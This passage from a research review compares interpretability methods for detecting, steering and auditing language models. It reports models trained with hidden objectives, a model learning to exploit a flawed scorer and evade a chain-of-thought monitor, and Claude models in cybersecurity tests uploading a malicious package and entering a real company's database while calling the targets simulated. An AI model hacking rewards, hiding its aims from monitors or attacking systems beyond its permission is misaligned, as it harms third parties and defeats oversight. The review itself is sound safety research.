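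One nonlinear method searches each activation separately for the few concepts that best account for it. Given the true directions, this search was right about 97% of the time on new combinations of concepts, so the activations contained the necessary information. When the search had to learn the directions itself, it scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe, but fell behind the probe when there were thousands. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Running the search on the directions an SAE learned didn't help much either, which suggests that the directions were the main problem.

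Nobody has yet shown this failure in a real language model, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the search with learned directions averaged 95.8%, the raw probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. The differences are small, and the search takes more computation for every input.

### Changing what a model writes

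A method that detects a concept well may be nearly useless for controlling it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both jobs, using two layers in each of two Gemma models and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs if anything. For the test of control, each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

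score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The table gives the average results. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method and trains one direction for both jobs.

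| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

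The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that much of what a probe detects has little effect on the model's answers. The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Using labelled examples to choose it raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from bad feature labels rather than missing features, but the better choice did not improve steering. Counting words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone, and the scores probably overstate how well every method detects concepts.

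In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had treated SAEs unfairly. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave each feature the tag whose posts most reliably activated it. They also dropped features with little direct effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate steering strength for each. These features scored below prompting, but on several sites they scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, which would put them far above difference of means.

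The reply shows that some SAE features are much better for steering than AxBench suggested, but its comparison with LoRA isn't like for like. AxBench gave every method a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts their SAE had captured best. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done so too. Features chosen only because they matched a tag, with no check of their effect on the output, steered almost as well, so for these features, at least, the label was a fair guide to what the feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for commercial products.

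Prompting does best partly because developers train models to follow instructions, but it can't replace steering when a researcher wants to change something the model wouldn't change on request. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised safety tests as tests. Telling the model to ignore signs of a test would have given it another sign. Researchers instead subtracted directions associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The 0% rate had therefore depended at least partly on something the edit removed. SAE features worked no better here than plain steering directions, which take less effort to produce.

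### Finding something nobody has named

All of these tests began with a concept that someone had already named. Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so researchers test discovery with a game in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known auditing game. They trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, even where those systems had mistaken preferences. One invented preference was for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.

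SAEs contributed to this success, but so did searching the training data, which included documents that described the mistaken preferences. The teams with access to either had access to both, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors access than for any single method. Natural language autoencoders have since helped auditing agents in similar games.

In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools, and tools that read the models' internals did not clearly improve its results overall. It did best with tools that generated many different prompts for the model. Some tools that worked well on their own helped little once the agent had to decide when to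 use them and how to interpret the results.

In their paper on predicting behaviour, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless list AuditBench among the studies in which internal tools helped. Both descriptions can be true, because success depends heavily on how the developers implanted the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also explain why these games may be too easy for internal tools. Training a model narrowly on one secret tends to leave traces of it in the activations, even when the prompt is unrelated. If the model has a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active just before it replies and pick out any that the conversation never mentioned. Similar strategies work on the model with the hidden objective. A behaviour that arose in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

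SAEs have a clearer advantage in research on texts. Movva and colleagues compared their SAE method with several others in a study of headlines, including asking a language model for ideas and using older statistical methods to group words into topics. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more hypotheses that held up statistically and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

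### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs on behaviour that nobody had implanted.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An agent found thousands of such cases by reading a model's responses, picking out anything unexpected and rerunning the model on edited prompts, usually 10 to 15 times per case.

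The researchers turned the results into claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an idea the investigating agent had chosen to test. A second agent then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma. It always saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for each of three models used as the second agent.

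| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers tried to get a better result by varying the number of questions the agent could ask and the number of tokens it could inspect, and by having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. Results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were no better.

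The agents did take the tools into account. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The autoencoder's descriptions helped the agent in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The agent was judging a claim that Gemma would change this advice if reminded that chatbots must reply in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from those that can't, and the agent correctly became more doubtful of the claim. In the second, Gemma had to look up information about people who stream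 video games, and it filled in the name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, which xqc is, and they led the agent to the wrong answer.

Since the autoencoder's descriptions almost never named a cause outright, the agent had to rely on vaguer hints. These were somewhat more common for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but adding them to the agent's own prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The agent could apparently already get most of the same information from the conversation.

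The test is also biased against internal tools, because every cause in it was in the prompt. Anyone with access to the model could check a proposed cause by editing the prompt, and an investigation cost only about $1.90 in fees for the investigating agent. Internal tools matter more for causes that no simple edit can isolate, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier questions is still a bad sign for the harder ones, where nobody can check the answers. That seems reasonable for these three tools, but it applies less to transcoders, which trace connections between features and weren't in the test.

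Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge such claims about themselves. The models improved a great deal, to within 0.03 AUROC of Opus given only the conversation. However, a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the first model tends to behave rather than from any special insight it has into its own workings.

### Do SAEs suit unknown concepts and probes known ones?

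Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, and probes to work with known ones. SAEs have done badly in tests of detection and steering, where the user names a concept, such as basketball, and the method has to find it or produce it. In discovery, the concept is the output rather than the input, and any concept that turns out to matter is useful.

The detection results fit this account well, but most of them aren't independent support, because Peng and colleagues built the account around them. Tatsat and Shater's later comparison mostly agrees with it. The evidence on discovery is thinner. Peng and colleagues describe two successes in detail, but only the study of headlines compared SAEs with other methods. The other study traced how Claude writes rhymes and does sums, without comparing the results with those of other methods.

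Researchers who already know the concept can choose simpler methods than an SAE, but a probe is the right one only for detecting the concept, not for steering the model towards it. In AxBench's steering tests, where every concept was known, the linear probe did even worse than the SAE, and prompting and fine-tuning did best. Jørgensen and Hansen then showed that SAE features can steer towards known concepts fairly well if someone uses labelled data to choose the features. For steering Sonnet 4.5, SAE features and plain directions did about equally well.

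Simpler methods can compete at discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known sentence dataset. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong, about a quarter of them according to a panel of three language models. An ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels exposed many of the same mistakes once the researchers checked where its predictions differed from the labels, even though finding errors nobody was looking for seems to be the kind of discovery SAEs are good for. AuditBench is harder to reconcile with the view that SAEs have an advantage in discovery, because the agent did not know the hidden behaviours and still did best by questioning the model.

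A cause that a tool seems to uncover may also be guessable from a description of the behaviour. The creators of natural language autoencoders published four cases in which they used the tool to find a possible cause of a model's odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours, without the causes, to two older Claude models that couldn't have read about them, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong result and reported the right answer because it had already worked out the answer itself. The first guess identified this cause every time.

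They conclude that language models can now supply plausible explanations for most odd behaviour, so the scarce skill is telling which explanation is right. The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't help with that task. Once an investigator has five candidate causes, all five are known, but detecting each one in the activations with a probe wouldn't show which one caused the behaviour.

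The guessing test doesn't cover the discovery of behaviours nobody has noticed yet, because the researchers began by describing a known behaviour to a language model. An auditor with a million transcripts and no particular suspicion has nothing to describe. A method that lists unexpected concepts could still show the auditor where to start reading.

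## What follows when the methods agree, and when they disagree?

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they tend to go wrong for different reasons, and disagreement may just mean that they measured different things. Researchers often recommend combining methods because one may catch what another misses, but this helps less the more their errors overlap.

### How much a second detector adds

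Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of harmful conversations, and a developer investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss the same conversation 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation r, and p is the rate at which each one misses, the formula is

both miss = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. If the detectors fail on exactly the same cases, they jointly miss 20%, and the second catches nothing the first missed.

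The overlap matters even more when a developer treats agreement as confirmation. The table assumes a service like the one in the probe example, with 100 harmful conversations in a million, where each detector also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It applies the same formula to both kinds of error.

| Errors of the two detectors | Harmful, missed by both | Harmful, flagged by both | Harmless, flagged by both | Share of joint alarms that are real |
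|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 72 | 5,049 | 1.4% |
| Identical | 20 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

An alarm from a single detector is real 0.8% of the time. When independent detectors agree, that rises to 39%, but when detectors with a correlation of 0.5 agree, it rises only to 1.4%.

Developers can measure how much two methods overlap only on cases where they know the right answer, and the results so far are mixed. Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors by combining a probe with a language model than by using either alone. When Karvonen and colleagues added hints from activation descriptions to an agent's own predictions, accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the hints overlapped with those predictions.

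### What the methods have in common

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders all treat a concept as a direction in activation space. If a model stores a concept in a more complicated way, all three may miss it, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for evidence that the concept is absent.

Tools that read the same layer also miss whatever that layer lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the model from the best-known auditing game. That model exploits the mistakes of reward models. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models in its descriptions. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned specific habits the model had learned. Earlier researchers who used SAE features had also found the concept near the midpoint but not in later layers. An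 auditor who applied both tools only to a late layer would have found no sign of the concept with either, and could have mistaken that agreement for evidence that the model lacked it.

Tools trained on the same data don't always fail together. In the same study, the researchers trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that didn't include the documents about reward models' mistakes. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA could describe that idea, probably because it started as a copy of the model under study and so began with some of its knowledge. Auditing agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, while the SAE didn't reliably help.

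Methods may also share the same errors because they rely on related language models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that started the NLA's training, and other Claude models graded many of the results. If Claude tends to describe ambiguous behaviour as suspicion of a test, that tendency could affect both the descriptions and the grades. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Two tools may also agree on less than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLA's descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features. For example, an active deception feature is consistent with many accounts of who is deceiving whom.

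### A wrong tool result and a reply in Russian

Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6 show how a second method can strengthen a finding. In one, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Claude had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately, so an auditor might well have suspected deception.

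The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and later relied on that stored answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Claude registered the mismatch as it answered, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

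In the attribution graph they then built, features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude read the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Claude drew on both when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on the "ends with 91" features.

The graph is useful support because it could have contradicted the descriptions. NLAs often invent details, but an invented story about a stored answer wouldn't make a matching feature appear at the right place in a graph. However, the graph supports only the claim about the stored answer, and the conclusion that Claude hadn't planned to deceive anyone still rests on the descriptions. A stored answer was also the obvious explanation, since it was the first guess of language models shown only what Claude had done. Suppressing the "91" features and checking whether Claude then reported 492 would be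 a more direct test.

The other investigation began when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

The researchers next examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language Claude would switch to well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not mentioning foreign languages at random.

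Claude seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, which suggested that some training examples might have paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language from small clues and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

The faulty training examples are stronger support than the attribution graph was in the arithmetic case, because they exist independently of Claude's activations and an NLA error could not have created them. Proving that they caused the behaviour would still require training a model without them. We can't tell from the word counts whether Claude believed the user was Russian or was only preparing to write in Russian.

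### Predicting the answer before the model states it

Methods can also disagree about the same piece of reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

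- A probe read the activations up to that point, with a learned weight for each token.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't make that clear.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, but the text monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in rates was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

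How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The smaller model had presumably memorized fewer of the answers and had to work out the rest.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the reasoning began, the probe's confidence in option B was already above 90%. It stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

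But some of the extra text accompanied a change in the probe's prediction. In a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. When the model identified the question as being about Python 3, both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Second thoughts and sudden realisations were about half as common per step in the 215 of 522 recall traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher. But the researchers did not find that these remarks consistently came before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

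The gap between probe and monitor shows that an observer with the right tool can often predict the answer long before the model states it, but not that the model has already decided. The probe learned to predict the final answer, which is easy to do on an easy question because the model knows the subject, but checking that answer may still be useful. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the skipped reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but some of it probably corrected mistakes.

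The three methods also had different tasks. The probe always had to choose an answer, while the monitor was supposed to wait until the text revealed one. A monitor that had to guess might have done much better on the recall questions by answering them itself. The researchers allowed "N/A" to discourage this. That makes sense if the aim is to find out when the text reveals a choice, but it also delays the monitor's answers somewhat relative to the probe's.

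The forced answers are the best evidence that the gap isn't just a quirk of the probe, because they come from the model itself and require no training on its activations. But they only show what the model would answer if stopped, and it may not have settled on that answer while it is still reasoning.

Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance in this study. A researcher who had tried only those might have drawn the opposite conclusion, that the model hadn't yet formed an answer and was relying entirely on its reasoning to reach one.

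### How much can activations add to the text?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on how much better a monitor can do with activations than with text alone. They compare two ideal monitors that make the best possible use of their evidence. Both see the prompt X and the written reasoning T, and one also sees the activations L. Each tries to predict some property Y of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. The difference in their accuracy satisfies

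0 ≤ accuracy with activations − accuracy with text ≤ √(2 · I(Y; L | X, T))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; L | X, T) measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt and the reasoning. If the activations add nothing, it is zero and the two monitors are equally accurate. This is true for an ideal monitor that knows the model and has the complete text, because it could recompute the activations.

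In the proof, an ideal monitor picks the most probable value of Y, so activations can improve its accuracy only by changing the probabilities of Y's possible values. Pinsker's inequality limits how far these probabilities can move for a given amount of information, and averaging this limit over all cases gives the formula.

For example, if the activations add 0.005 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 20 points. For a yes-or-no property, the bound stops being useful at 0.125 nats, where it reaches 50 points. An ideal text monitor is already right at least half the time, so the gain can't exceed 50 points anyway.

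The bound is a ceiling, so even a high value doesn't mean that activations will help. It also applies only to ideal monitors. Real ones can get worse with more evidence, as Gemini did when it could consult activation descriptions. A real text monitor can also miss information that the text contains. Anwar and colleagues say this can happen because the monitor misunderstands how the model's reasoning leads to its output, or because it fails to recognise the property it is looking for. The monitor's delay in *Reasoning Theater* therefore doesn't measure how much information was missing from the text.

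How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on its training. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on hard maths problems, using a flawed scorer that accepted any negative number as correct. When rewarded only for its score, the model learned to exploit the flaw in 99% of its answers, often after writing what looked like genuine working. A monitor that read only the prompt and the reasoning classified 32% of cases correctly, even though the model had not been trained to evade it. When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%.

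They then added a reward for reasoning that made the model's particular answer easier to predict. Exploitation fell to about 1%, and the monitor's accuracy rose to 94%. The drop in exploitation is impressive, but the accuracy figure is little evidence that the monitor can detect exploitation. With so few cases left, a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored about 99%.

### Several methods on the same security incidents

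Anthropic used several methods in its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

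Anthropic had first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It treated them mainly as operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

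The first reason for doubt came when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently in context.

Investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers, but by action 250 it did so in only about 15%. Presenting the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read raised the rate from 13% to 27%. These answers are hard to take at face value, but their inconsistency is evidence that the model's stated certainty didn't depend only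 on the facts.

Resampling gave the clearest evidence about what controlled the behaviour. Investigators edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to the upload, making the internet look more obviously real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. When the tool output included a line explicitly placing the host on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. The model's stated doubts therefore had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unmistakable.

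Anthropic examined the activations with two tools. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. On this measure, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more prominent when the model described its surroundings as simulated than in a matched control (11.6% of tokens against 8.2%). Anthropic also used an NLA on 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real, even though the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated.

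Anthropic treats agreement between these tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present, but calls the results inconclusive on their own. That caution seems right, because both tools read the same model's activations, and the 44 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA produces similar descriptions when the surroundings really are simulated. Some descriptions also referred to "building a justification for continuing", which might just accurately describe the text the model was writing. The case for revising the July conclusion would be nearly as strong without the activation tools, because most of the evidence comes from changing the model's input and checking what it did.

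Claude's reasoning was a better guide in the incident involving Opus 4.7. That model wrote that it had found a real company's website but assumed the company was part of the exercise. If permission was what mattered to the model, more evidence that the company was real should have made little difference. Investigators added a record showing that the company had existed for years, and the share of runs in which the model accessed the site barely changed, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the share to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The experiment could have proved the written reasoning wrong, but the two supported each other.

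In another incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When investigators reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so someone who read only the original transcript could wrongly conclude that the model reliably backs off from real targets.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. When the monitor had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the claims about a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The opposite happened with the internal research model, whose actions alone didn't trigger the monitor but whose written recognition of the harm did.

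Giving one monitor all the evidence is therefore different from running two monitors separately, because a misleading explanation can lead a monitor that sees both to dismiss a suspicious action. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm. On these results, that would have caught both incidents, but the developer would also have to handle false alarms from both monitors.

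## Is a reliable method out of reach, or only not yet found?

No one has proved that a reliable method is impossible. For narrow tasks such as detecting requests for cyberattacks, developers can already measure how often their tools go wrong. Explanations of how a model reached an answer are harder to check because nobody knows independently what a large model computed. A plausible but wrong explanation can look the same as a correct one, so researchers could find a reliable method and have no way to recognise it.

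Neuroscientists have had similar trouble. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. A scan covers so many places that some will seem predictive by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

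Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers are making the same kind of mistake. Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 features, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to match a given concept by luck. About 74 will then appear to represent the concept even if none does.

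They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should state what else could have produced the evidence, test the explanation against that alternative and report how uncertain the result is. This would rule out many false explanations, but an explanation that beats one alternative may still be wrong. To check it directly, researchers need a model whose workings they already know.

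### Planting the answer

Researchers can check explanations of a model's behaviour if they trained the cause into the model themselves. In the auditing game with the model that exploits reward models' mistakes, Anthropic kept a strict information barrier between the people who trained the model and the four teams who investigated it. After a period of open-ended investigation, the teams learned one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had picked up and had to explain its root cause, which the organisers had chosen and could mark the explanations against.

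However, the organisers knew what they had trained the model to do, but not how it did it. Cooney and colleagues had this problem with models trained to lie, some of which may have learned only to give a false reply on cue. Planted behaviours can also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave traces throughout a model's activations. An auditor who finds nine out of ten planted secrets may therefore find a much smaller share of the problems that arise in ordinary training.

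### A small model with known parts

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token and sets the rest to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. SAEs and transcoders are designed to find sums like this in ordinary models, where nobody knows the true directions. In this model, the researchers could compare the features these tools found with the true directions.

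The neurons are mostly easy to interpret. One responds to words for planning, another to loud noises and a third to the moral at the end of a story. Given only a short description of each neuron, GPT-4o-mini predicted with 86.6% accuracy when that neuron would be active. Its accuracy was 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also looked for circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They added neurons to a circuit until it did well on two measures:

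faithfulness = P("eat") with only the circuit / P("eat") in the full model

completeness = P("eat") without the circuit / P("eat") in the full model

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. On its own, it gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93, but the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 0.20 when those neurons are off, so the circuit doesn't fully account for the prediction. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95.

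The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. For each real direction, they found the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because the closest of 8,192 will usually partly align with the real direction by chance.

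The transcoder did better than the SAE, although its task should have been harder. It had to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, while the SAE received the same output it had to rebuild. Both tools also had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. The transcoder stayed ahead when Korznikov and colleagues changed the sparsity and tried two other designs. They suggest that an SAE can rebuild an output from any convenient set of directions, while a transcoder must also reproduce how the MLP responds to its input, which rules out many of those sets.

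The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 1%, yet its features were well off the true directions on average. An earlier test on artificial activations had also found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. One could object that the directions in that test were random, but this model learned its directions from text.

But the model is very small and learned from very simple text. Korznikov and colleagues note that its neurons capture things like sentence patterns and the states of characters, and that it cannot do abstract reasoning. It is also sparse by design, so tools that look for sparse features may do worse on a model that isn't. Only its MLPs have known parts, while attention works as in any other model.

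The researchers also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the one with 8,192. The smaller MLP reproduced the outputs with a normalised error of 7.8%, but each of its neurons drew mostly on about 150 of the original ones. One neuron mixed parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The two MLPs produce nearly the same outputs with very different parts, so nobody could work out an MLP's parts from its outputs alone.

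### Testing an explanation by its predictions

For a commercial model, researchers usually have to judge an explanation by whether it predicts something new. This worked well when features for adding 6 and 9 predicted the year of a journal volume, and when the theory about Claude's replies in Russian led researchers to faulty training examples. A good explanation makes predictions that could be wrong. In these cases, the year could have stayed the same and the faulty examples might not have existed.

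But researchers can only test a prediction in situations they think to try. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two explanations that failed when the situation changed. In 2021, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared with a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

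Some of the most important claims about an AI system make hardly any predictions that people can check. For example, an honest model and one that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could give identical answers in every test. Two different explanations can also make the same predictions about everything the researcher measures.

### Two circuits that pass the same tests

A tiny network shows how this can happen. It has to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. It adds up the contributions of three components and sets any negative total to zero:

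- S adds 1 for each switch that is on.
- A subtracts 2 when both switches are on.
- B subtracts 2 when the switches match, whether both are on or both are off.

| Switches on | S | A | B | Output of whole network | Output of S and A only | Output of S and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

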